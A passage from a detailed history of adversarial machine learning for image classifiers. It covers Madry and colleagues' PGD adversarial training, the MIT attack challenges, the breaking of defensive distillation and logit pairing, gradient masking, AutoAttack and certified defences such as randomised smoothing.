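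University researchers and public money also contributed. Nicolas Papernot of Pennsylvania State University did part of his work on ensemble training while at Google Brain. He held a Google PhD fellowship, and the US Army Research Laboratory and Army Research Office helped fund the project.

Papernot and Goodfellow also maintained CleverHans, a free library of attacks and adversarial training code. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), a set of Goodfellow's slides, explains that the name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language, much as a classifier may give right answers for the wrong reasons. The code was originally in OpenAI's public repository, according to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), which also lists AdversariaLib, a similar library from the Cagliari group.

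Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, argued that researchers needed shared code because high accuracy under attack might only mean that the attack was badly programmed. This version's 26 authors included researchers from Google Brain, the security company Symantec, Berkeley, Toronto and MIT. They wrote that researchers using CleverHans could "be assured" that high benchmark accuracy meant a robust model. That was too optimistic, because the library included FGSM, and a network with misleading gradients could score well against even a correct implementation of it.

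## 2017: Madry's group at MIT and training against projected gradient descent

In June 2017, five researchers at MIT got training on many-step attacks to work on small images. Kurakin and colleagues had tried such training on ImageNet without success. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treated attack and defence as two parts of one optimisation problem and tested whether standard methods could solve it.

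Aleksander Mądry, Aleksandar Makelov, Ludwig Schmidt, Dimitris Tsipras and Adrian Vladu came to the subject from optimisation and theoretical computer science. Mądry was known for fast network-flow algorithms, some developed with Vladu. The five listed their names alphabetically, as theorists usually do.

All five authors gave MIT as their affiliation, but Google helped pay for the research. Schmidt held a Google PhD Fellowship, and Mądry, Makelov and Tsipras acknowledged a Google Research Fellowship and a Sloan Research Fellowship. The US National Science Foundation funded everyone but Schmidt. Wojciech Matusik, an MIT professor, provided computing resources.

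### One formula for attack and defence

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues looked for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

minimise ρ(θ) over θ, where ρ(θ) = E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S ]

Here θ is the weights, x an image, y its correct label, L the loss, and E the average over images and labels. S is the set of permitted changes δ, such as all changes of at most ε per pixel. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most for fixed weights. The developer looks for weights that keep the average loss low even under such changes, which is the outer minimisation. Such min-max formulas go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, and two earlier papers had applied them to neural networks using one-step attacks.

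The formula defines robustness without reference to any particular attack. With the usual loss, a value below 0.69 means the network gives the correct class a probability above one half. So if the inner maximum for an image is below 0.69, no permitted change to that image can fool the network. But nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, and an attack gives only a lower bound on it.

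FGSM solves the inner problem as if the loss were linear. Mądry and colleagues used a stronger attack, projected gradient descent, and trained only on the altered images, unlike Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy.

### Projected gradient descent on two pixels

Their attack was projected gradient descent (PGD) with a random start. It combines gradient steps with projection, as the Cagliari attack of 2013 did, and differs from the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues mainly in starting from a random point within the permitted range instead of the original image. From there it repeats one update for a set number of steps:

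x_new = Π(x_old + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_old, y)))

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any pixel that has left the permitted range to the nearest permitted value.

Take an image with two pixels, (0.50, 0.80), a budget of ε = 0.10 and a step of α = 0.04. If u and v are the changes to the two pixels, let the loss be

L = 1 + 2u − v + 60uv

The slopes of the loss are 2 + 60v for the first pixel and −1 + 60u for the second. Suppose the random start is (0.57, 0.83), so u = 0.07 and v = 0.03. The slopes there are 3.8 and 3.2. Both are positive, so the step increases both pixels and moves the image to (0.61, 0.87). The first pixel may not exceed 0.60, so projection gives (0.60, 0.87). This update raises the loss from about 1.24 to 1.55. A second update reaches the corner of the permitted square, (0.60, 0.90), where the loss is 1.70, the highest value in the square.

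| Attack | Final image | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.50, 0.80) | 1.00 |
| FGSM | (0.60, 0.70) | 0.70 |
| PGD from (0.57, 0.83) | (0.60, 0.90) | 1.70 |
| PGD from (0.44, 0.75) | (0.40, 0.70) | 1.50 |

FGSM lowers the loss here because the slopes at the original image point to the wrong corner. Taking small steps from the original image also fails, because the first step leads to (0.54, 0.76), where both slopes have changed sign, and the next step leads back. With a random start, PGD can avoid this loop, though it may end at the second-best corner.

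During training, the program runs PGD on every image in the batch, keeps the correct labels and updates the weights using the altered images. Mądry and colleagues saw no need for several random starts per image, since each image gets a new one each time it comes up. With seven attack steps, each weight update requires eight gradient computations instead of one, so training takes about eight times as much computation as usual. FGSM training takes only twice the usual amount.

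### Danskin's theorem and where it fails

To solve the outer problem by gradient descent, a developer needs to know how the worst-case loss changes with the weights. This seems difficult because the worst change to an image may depend on the weights too. Mądry and colleagues used a theorem that John Danskin published in 1967 to justify ignoring that dependence.

Let g(θ, δ) be the loss on one image after change δ, and let φ(θ) be its maximum over all permitted δ. The theorem requires S to be compact, which for a set of pixel changes means closed and bounded. The gradient of g with respect to θ must also exist and vary continuously with both θ and δ. If a single change δ* attains the maximum, then

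∇φ(θ) = ∇g(θ, δ*), with both gradients taken with respect to θ

The developer can therefore find the worst change, treat it as fixed and compute the weight gradient as usual. In the four-feature classifier from the background section, the worst change depends only on the signs of the weights. A small weight update normally doesn't flip any signs, so the worst change stays the same.

Real networks do not meet all these conditions. ReLU units and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, put kinks in the loss where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argued that training would practically never land exactly on a kink. A more serious problem is that PGD may find only a local maximum. They argued that the theorem still applies if S is restricted to a region where that maximum is the highest point. Training is then guaranteed to make progress only against attacks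 within that region, and the loss at the true worst change could rise. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes that the theorem does not strictly apply when the attack solves the inner problem inexactly, although the training works well in practice.

The paper's corollary to the theorem was also wrong. It stated that a step against the weight gradient at any worst change δ lowers the worst-case loss, provided the gradient is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample in which the worst-case loss rises however small the step.

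The trouble comes when several changes tie for the worst. Take a model with two weights, a and b, both currently zero, and suppose that the attacker's two worst changes lead to these losses:

loss under change A = 1 + 2a + b

loss under change B = 1 − a + b

Both losses are 1. Training on change A alone moves the weights against the gradient (2, 1), for instance to a = −0.2 and b = −0.1. The loss under A falls to 0.5, but the loss under B increases to 1.1, so the worst-case loss rises. Lowering b alone would have reduced both losses.

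The error in the proof was to assume that because the worst-case loss rises when the weights move along the gradient, it must fall when they move the opposite way. At a kink, the loss can rise in both directions, as the absolute value of a number does from zero. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the remedy that Latorre and colleagues proposed: find several adversarial examples for each image and use the best weighted average of their gradients. In the example, weighting A by one third and B by two thirds gives the gradient (0, 1), and a step against it lowers both losses equally.

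Latorre and colleagues concede that ordinary PGD training still does better than this remedy on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and that current theory cannot explain why.

There is also no general theoretical guarantee that the training process converges. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, studied a game in which the attacker and classifier take turns making their best reply. They proved that play may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although the game has a robust equilibrium. Dalvi and colleagues' spam filters had similarly alternated between two levels of performance. The proof does not directly apply to PGD training, which makes only a small weight update at each turn.

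The case for the method therefore rests on experiments. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training, as it should if the weight updates were helping. But PGD might have missed changes to the input that raised the loss more, so they also had to show that it finds nearly the worst change.

### A hundred thousand random starts

A deep network's loss has many local maxima within the permitted range, and earlier researchers had concluded that finding a good one was intractable. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD many times on the same image from different random starts. They used the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks.

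Madry's group tested five images from each dataset, starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each image and continuing each run until the loss levelled off. The final losses for an image clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. This held for ordinary networks and for adversarially trained ones, whose losses were much lower.

The runs ended at different points. The final images were about as far apart as random points within the permitted range, and the changes were nearly at right angles to one another. The loss dipped midway along a straight line between two maxima but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of the changes pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so a one-step attack could not have found them.

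Mądry and colleagues concluded that the inner problem is tractable in practice because almost all good local maxima harm the network about equally. They acknowledged that a much higher maximum might exist in an isolated spot that gradient methods seldom reach. Five images per collection is also a small sample, and their results on digits suggest that the starting point matters somewhat. 100-step PGD reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 91.8% with one start and to 89.3% with twenty, so about 250 of the 10,000 test images fooled the network only when PGD had more than one start.

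### Small networks could not learn the task

Even a perfect solution to the min-max problem is of little use if the lowest achievable loss is high. Mądry and colleagues argued that a robust classifier needs a more complicated decision boundary than an ordinary one, because it has to separate the boxes of permitted changes around the images rather than just the images themselves.

For digits, they began with a tiny network that had two filters in its first convolutional layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks learned to classify ordinary digits well, but when trained on PGD examples, they gave every image the same label. Larger networks learned to resist the attack.

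For CIFAR-10, they compared a standard ResNet, a common type of image classifier, with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. The table shows accuracy on test images, with a budget of 8 on the 255-level brightness scale, or ε = 8/255:

| Training images | Network | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Clean | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
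| FGSM | Standard | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | Standard | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Both FGSM-trained networks classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, an effect Kurakin and colleagues had called label leaking. PGD fooled both networks on practically every image. Training on PGD examples lowered accuracy on clean images somewhat but provided real resistance to both attacks.

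On CIFAR-10, the extra width raised the PGD-trained network's accuracy by 7.9 percentage points on clean images but by only 2.1 points under PGD. On the training images, the average loss on PGD examples fell from 1.11 to 0.022. A loss of 0.022 corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the correct class. Training had thus almost solved the min-max problem on those images, yet the wide network still misclassified more than half of the test images under PGD. Network size was therefore not the only obstacle to robustness on new images.

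### 89% on digits, 46% on photographs

The main digit network had two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters. Mądry and colleagues trained it with 40 PGD steps of 0.01 and a budget of ε = 0.3, which lets an attacker change every pixel by almost a third of the brightness range. An ordinary network of the same design classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly but only 6.4% of FGSM examples. The PGD-trained network did much better under attack:

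| Attack on the PGD-trained digit network | Steps | Random starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |
| PGD, made for a separately trained copy | 100 | 20 | 95.7% |

For CIFAR-10, they trained against a seven-step attack that could change each pixel value by up to 2 brightness levels per step and 8 in total. The wide network's accuracy was 50.0% against this attack and 45.8% against a 20-step version. It was 46.8% against a 30-step attack using Carlini and Wagner's loss, which is based on the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. Mądry and colleagues called these results significant but "still far from satisfactory".

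The PGD-trained networks were more vulnerable to attacks using their own gradients than to attacks made for other networks. On CIFAR-10, seven-step PGD examples made for a separately trained copy of the network reduced the original's accuracy to 64.2%, while the direct attack reduced it to 50.0%. Google's one-step training had produced the reverse pattern, a sign of misleading gradients that the PGD-trained networks did not show. The robust network still correctly classified 86.0% of the examples made for an ordinary network, so an attacker without the weights would do much better to train a robust surrogate.

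The digit network owed much of its success to the images being mostly black and white. Mądry and colleagues found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. Such a filter outputs zero for every pixel below a certain brightness. With ε = 0.3, an attacker can brighten a black pixel only to 0.3 and darken a white one only to 0.7, so a threshold between those values still separates black from white. Photographs contain every shade in between, so thresholds cannot protect a photo classifier in this way.

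Thresholds alone were not enough to make digit classifiers robust either. Mądry and colleagues built thresholds and the other techniques the network seemed to use into classifiers by hand, without adversarial training. A simple PGD attack fooled the resulting models on every test image.

### An open invitation to attackers

Researchers had broken many proposed defences soon after publication, so the MIT group invited outsiders to attack this one. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out the rules in *mnist challenge*. They published the training code and the network's design but kept the weights secret. They also posted a digital fingerprint of the weights file so that anyone could later check they had not swapped it. Contestants altered the 10,000 test images by up to 0.3 per pixel and e-mailed them in, and the group measured how many the secret network still classified correctly.

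The best of the group's own sample attacks reduced the network's accuracy to 96.08%. Within about a week, Florian Tramèr, lead author on the ensemble-training paper, lowered it to 93.54% with PGD examples made for three adversarially trained copies of the network. In September an entry that used a second neural network to generate the examples lowered it to 92.76%, the lowest figure before the contest closed in October. A parallel contest on photographs, described in *cifar10 challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), began with a sample attack that reduced accuracy to 63.39%, and no contestant beat it.

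The group then released the secret weights and kept separate leaderboards for attackers who used them:

| White-box attack | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Digits: 100-step PGD, one start | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| Digits: 100-step PGD, 50 starts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| Digits: best entry | August 2021 | 88.00% |
| CIFAR-10: 20-step PGD, one start | December 2017 | 47.04% |
| CIFAR-10: 20-step PGD, ten starts | August 2018 | 45.21% |
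| CIFAR-10: best entry by that month | August 2018 | 44.71% |

In almost four years, attackers lowered the figure for digits only 1.62 percentage points below the result of the group's strongest PGD run. For CIFAR-10, they lowered it by 2.33 points in eight months, and most of that drop came from simply running PGD ten times. The secret networks came from separate training runs, so their starting figures differ slightly from the paper's.

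The small drops are good evidence that the original figures were roughly right for these budgets. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, ICLR 2018) cites further support from Carlini and others, who used formal verification and found that PGD training increased robustness to any attack under the same kind of limit. Later researchers also tested PGD training alongside rival defences.

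### Is PGD a "universal" attack?

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary. A first-order attack uses only the gradients of the loss with respect to the input. If no such attack finds much higher losses than PGD, a network that withstands PGD should withstand them all. They compared this to cryptography, where a system only has to resist opponents with realistic computing power. They considered the class of first-order attacks broad enough to be useful because nearly all practical optimisation in deep learning relies on gradients.

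The paper's abstract made a stronger claim, a guarantee against "any adversary". Mądry and colleagues changed this to "a well-defined class of adversaries" in the conference version, but their 2019 online revision still has the original wording.

Even within the class, plain PGD turned out not to be the strongest attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, pointed out that its step size is fixed regardless of how well the search is going. Their Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss or if the search has stopped finding new highs. They ran both attacks on the MIT group's digit and photo networks, giving ordinary PGD 1,000 steps and a choice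 of seven step sizes. Auto-PGD found a higher loss every time and almost always lowered accuracy further.

The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Across 43 defended models, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best version of ordinary PGD with the usual loss, and 54.00% under Auto-PGD with the same loss. When Croce and Hein switched to a loss based on the relative gaps between class scores, the averages fell to 50.47% for PGD and 48.53% for Auto-PGD. Many of the models came from other groups, and some had misleading gradients, so these averages do not apply to the MIT networks in particular.

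One reason for the difference is that the usual loss can be useless to an attacker when a network is very confident. Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct one a score 200 points higher than the other. The wrong class then has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in standard 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient vanishes and PGD stops. Dividing both scores by 100 leaves the predicted label unchanged but gives the correct class a probability of 88%, and the attack can proceed. An attacker who uses the gradient of a poorly chosen loss may therefore miss adversarial examples that another first-order attack would find.

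An attack can also raise the loss without causing an error. With three classes, probabilities of 36% for the correct class and 32% for each of the others give a loss of 1.02, but the label is still right. If the correct class gets 45% and the others get 50% and 5%, the loss is only 0.80, but the label is wrong. Maximising the loss selects the first outcome over the second. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trace weaknesses of adversarial training to this use of the loss as a substitute for classification error, and propose that attacker and defender optimise different quantities.

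The conjecture does not cover attacks that use no gradients. Mądry and colleagues expected these attacks to be weaker because they use less information. But on the digit leaderboard, Francesco Croce's Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 88.25%, while PGD with 50 starts reduced it to 89.62%.

The gap was much larger when the attacker's changes were measured by a different distance. In the original version of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the group reported that the digit network, trained only with a per-pixel limit, also had "quite good accuracy" under PGD with an L2 budget of 4.5. That budget allows an attacker to turn 20 pixels from black to white, and the group noted that some of the altered digits could confuse a person. This accuracy might have raised doubts about the attack, since a classifier can hardly be right about an image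 whose true class has changed.

Later researchers found that tests with PGD had overestimated the network's resistance. In the 2019 revision, Mądry and colleagues accepted this and added results from an attack that uses only the network's decisions. Under L2 limits, the network was far more fragile than the PGD tests had indicated, though still more robust than an ordinary one. They suggested that the learned thresholds hide the gradient, since a filter that outputs zero for a dark pixel has a slope of zero there. PGD training had itself produced gradient masking, which went unnoticed while the tests relied on gradients.

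The digit network's accuracy also dropped sharply once the attacker's budget rose slightly above the 0.3 used in training, probably because its thresholds fitted that value so closely. For example, if a filter ignores every pixel darker than 0.35, an attacker limited to 0.3 cannot make it respond to a black pixel, but one allowed 0.4 can. On CIFAR-10, accuracy declined more gradually as the budget grew.

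## 2016–2020: Which defences survived independent attack

PGD training became the standard defence for image classifiers largely because it kept working when other researchers attacked it. It multiplied the computation needed for training and lowered accuracy on clean images, so researchers proposed many less demanding alternatives. In late 2018, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that attackers had broken almost all proposed defences, with adversarial training a prominent exception.

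### Defensive distillation and the vanishing gradient

One of the first alternatives to attract wide attention came from Pennsylvania State University, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the US Army Research Laboratory. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) adapted distillation, which compresses a large network by training a small one on its output probabilities. These probabilities contain more information than a label. For example, if a network gives a handwritten digit a 60% chance of being a 7 and a 40% chance of being a 1, the second network can learn that the two shapes are similar.

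Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and used the method to make the second one less sensitive to small changes. They also modified the softmax. An ordinary softmax makes each probability proportional to e^z, where z is the class's score, or logit. Theirs used e^(z/T), and a higher "temperature" T brings the probabilities closer together. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
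2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Set T back to 1 when the second network is in use.

Defensive distillation cut the success rate of an attack that aimed for a chosen wrong label from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10 photographs. It also shrank the gradients the attack relied on by a factor of up to 10³⁰, which Papernot and colleagues took as evidence of a smoother classifier. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel's *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* reported that the defence also stopped FGSM. A developer needed only one extra training run and no adversarial examples. According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), the defence's designers later called this its "most appealing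 aspect".

That same month, Carlini and Wagner at Berkeley broke defensive distillation in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). Their slightly modified version of a standard attack produced the label they wanted on 96.4% of digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

The defence had worked by making the logits larger. Training divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger to compensate. For example, a two-class network that gives the correct class a probability of 95% at T = 100 needs a gap of 294 between its logits. At T = 1, a gap that large makes the gradient round to zero, the same failure that can stop PGD with the usual loss. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

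In a longer paper that August, they presented attacks that use the logits directly. For a target label t, the attack lowers

f(x′) = max(largest logit of any other class − logit of t, −κ)

while keeping the change to the image small. The function falls as the target overtakes the other classes, and stops falling once its lead reaches κ. These attacks succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. The table gives the average change needed to reach a randomly chosen label:

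| Measure of change | Digits, ordinary | Digits, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added "almost no value". That is slightly harsh, since two of the distances for CIFAR-10 nearly doubled, but a change of 0.023 is still only about six of the 255 brightness levels. In the original tests, raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 had cut the attack's success rate on digits from 91% to 0.5%. Under the new L2 attack, temperature made no difference; its correlation with the size of the required change was −0.05.

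They also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. Adversarial examples made with κ = 40 for an ordinary network transferred to the distilled one almost every time, whereas κ = 20 was enough for transfer between two ordinary networks. They could not explain why FGSM still failed after they had rescaled the logits.

According to the 2022 tutorial, some of the defence's designers later revised it to try to avoid the problem. Carlini and Wagner turned to methods that try to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly, and their attack got past ten of them, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018).

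### A slope turned into a staircase

Distillation was a case of gradient masking, which is easiest to picture with a single input. Suppose a classifier computes the score g(x) = x − 0.5 and assigns label A when the score is zero or more and label B otherwise. The score has a slope of 1 everywhere. An attacker who starts at x = 0.62 and can change x by up to 0.2 follows the slope down to x = 0.42, which changes the label to B.

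Now suppose the developer rounds every input to the nearest tenth before computing the score, which turns the line into a staircase. The step at x = 0.62 is flat, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack does not move the input. But 0.42 is still an adversarial example, because it rounds to 0.4, which still gets label B. An attacker can reach it by using the slope of the original line.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, turned this trick into a general attack. They used the real defence to compute the network's output, but when computing the gradient they substituted a smooth approximation for the part that had no useful slope. They also countered two other kinds of masking. Some defences alter the image or the network at random, so the gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the next. The attacker therefore averages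 the gradient over many draws. Other defences pass the image through a long chain of computations in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The attacker can rewrite the input in terms of other variables that bypass the chain.

### Seven of nine defences at one conference

Athalye, of MIT, and the two Berkeley researchers tried these attacks on defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference. They examined all nine that claimed to resist white-box attacks without offering a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The three researchers broke six of them completely and one partly, keeping to the budget and assumptions of each original paper. The table shows the defences for which they give accuracy under attack both before and after:

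| Defence | Accuracy in earlier tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image from altered pixels or clean patches | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding, which Goodfellow helped to design, is a staircase much like the one above. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break up the linear behaviour that Goodfellow blamed for adversarial examples. They trained the network against an attack they had built for encoded images, but that attack was weak, so the network did not learn to resist stronger ones. Under independent attack its accuracy was 30%, well below what PGD training achieved without the encoding.

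The designers of random resizing had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried it out and got the label they wanted on every image. They also found that PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move each image toward a more probable one, gave no extra robustness when combined with PGD training. Defense-GAN, which replaces a digit with the closest one a generative model can produce, was the only defence they broke partly, with an attack that succeeded on 45% of digits.

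The two remaining defences both used adversarial training. PGD training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when pixel values could change by up to 0.031, or about 8 brightness levels, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute any of the MIT group's claims. Cascade adversarial training also withstood attack, but its paper had claimed only 16% accuracy against changes about half as large, where PGD training kept over 70%. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that PGD training was hard to apply to ImageNet and gave limited protection when changes were measured with a different distance metric.

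They also listed five results that suggest masked gradients:

- A one-step attack fools more images than a many-step attack. The longer attack has probably got stuck.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients does better than a white-box attack, as happened with Google's one-step training.
- An attack with no limit on the changes still fails on some images. It could simply have replaced the whole image.
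- Random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack much more successful.

The thermometer encoding paper had already reported one of these signs. Its best network was 80% accurate under the paper's own white-box attack but only 67% accurate on examples made for a different network. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list of signs may not catch every case, and even a PGD attack gave misleading results on the next prominent defence.

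### Google's logit pairing

The open question about ImageNet prompted a team at Google Brain to try PGD training there. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, got it to run, but with a budget of 16 brightness levels the network was only 3.9% accurate against attacks aimed at chosen wrong labels. They then added a penalty to the loss:

adversarial training loss + λ × average of ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖²

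Here f(x) is the list of logits for a clean image, f(x̃) is the list for its adversarial version, and λ weights the penalty. If a network gives the two versions logits of (6, 1) and (3, 2), it labels both correctly, but the penalty is 3² + 1² = 10. Kannan and colleagues reasoned that ordinary adversarial training teaches a network that both images belong to the same class, but not that they are nearly the same picture. With the penalty, accuracy under attack rose to 27.9%, though none of their attacks took more than ten steps.

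In July 2018 Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, three MIT researchers, tested Google's released models in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They first ran Google's evaluation code and found that accuracy dropped considerably when they raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen label 98.6% of the time. When the attack could produce any wrong label, accuracy was 0.1%. The penalty had made the loss bumpier around each image, so PGD needed more steps to find the adversarial examples that were still there.

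Engstrom and colleagues also argued that the method departed from the min-max formula. It trained partly on clean images, and its training attack moved each image toward a chosen wrong label instead of trying to maximise the loss. A network can resist attacks that aim for one particular label and still fail against attacks that succeed with any wrong label.

The Google authors acknowledged the result privately. They said the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released and were investigating. The MIT test therefore showed that the released network was not robust, but the 27.9% figure remained unchecked.

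Mosbach and colleagues, at Saarland University and the University of Tübingen, tested the method more broadly. They included two cheaper versions that Google had proposed, neither of which needs adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of random pairs of images similar, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 digits with a budget of 0.3:

| Training method | Usual PGD, 40 steps | 200 larger steps | 200 larger steps, 10,000 starts |
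|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| PGD training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| PGD training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

The two methods that needed little computation gave almost no real protection. Adversarial logit pairing appeared to improve PGD training under the usual attack but slightly lowered its accuracy under the strongest one. When Mosbach and colleagues trained on equal numbers of clean and adversarial digits, pairing instead raised accuracy from 88.2% to 89.9%, a difference of 17 images that may well be due to chance. On CIFAR-10 the best gain was 3.4 percentage points.

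The results in the last column took up to two billion gradient computations per network, far more than most researchers would use in a test. But as Athalye and colleagues had argued, making an attack need more computation is a poor defence. A network is no more robust if attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

### Towards a common test

University researchers had carried out most of these tests. The main corporate exception was Google-owned DeepMind, where Jonathan Uesato and colleagues also attacked recent defences in 2018, using a method that estimates gradients from random changes to the input. Teams of university and company researchers then did much of the work to turn this experience into rules.

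The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues included a checklist for anyone proposing a defence. The checklist included running an attack until more steps no longer help, confirming that accuracy falls to zero as the allowed perturbation grows, and releasing code and trained models. Only four of the nine ICLR defences had come with complete code.

The guide also called for adaptive attacks, which a tester designs for a particular defence after learning how it works. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini, Mądry and Wieland Brendel, from Stanford, Google, MIT and Tübingen, broke thirteen published defences, even though the designers had tried to test them adaptively. No single attack worked on all thirteen, and breaking each defence required some study of what it did and where it was weak.

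That takes skill and time, so Croce and Hein at Tübingen built a test that anyone could run unchanged. AutoAttack (2020) combines four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one using the usual loss and the other a loss based on gaps between class scores. The third searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, alters random square patches and keeps the changes that help the attack. It doesn't use gradients, so masking them does not affect it.

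AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Attacks often succeed on different images. If two attacks each fool 30 of 100 images with no overlap, only 40 survive both. AutoAttack needs no tuning because Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size and the other attacks use the same settings for every network. Researchers therefore cannot weaken the test by choosing poor settings, as happened when logit pairing was tested with PGD's default settings.

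Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, to more than 50 published models and, in all but one case, found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. It soon became the usual basis for comparing image defences. But AutoAttack does not adapt to the defence being tested, so a new kind of defence may still mask its gradients in a way that defeats all four attacks.

### Defences with a proof

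Some researchers avoided this contest by proving that no attack within a given budget could succeed. In 2018 Eric Wong and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University computed a region containing every output a network could produce for permitted changes to an image. If the whole region has the correct label, no permitted change can cause an error. They trained networks to classify even the worst point in this region correctly. On handwritten digits, they guaranteed an error rate below 6% against any attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.1. The MIT group had used a budget of 0.3, but without a guarantee. The method was difficult to apply to large classifiers because the computed region is larger than the true set of outputs, and the excess grows with the size of the network.

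Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Kolter developed at Carnegie Mellon in 2019, works with a network of any size. The developer adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the most common label. If this label wins a share p of the votes, no change with an L2 length below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the outcome, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. Since the true share has to be estimated from a sample, the guarantee has a small, chosen probability of being wrong.

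On ImageNet, the three researchers guaranteed 49% accuracy against any attack whose changes have an L2 length of up to 0.5. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values of a photograph, a change of that size alters each value by about a third of one brightness level. Changing every value by 8 levels, the usual L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10, would give an L2 length of about 12.

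## 2013–2025: Who was first? The claims compared

Many papers on adversarial examples trace the field's history to Szegedy and colleagues, whose work on deep networks went online in December 2013 and appeared at a conference in 2014. Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (December 2017) called this starting date the "primary misconception" about the field and cited eleven recent papers, eight on computer security and three on computer vision, that had implicitly accepted it.

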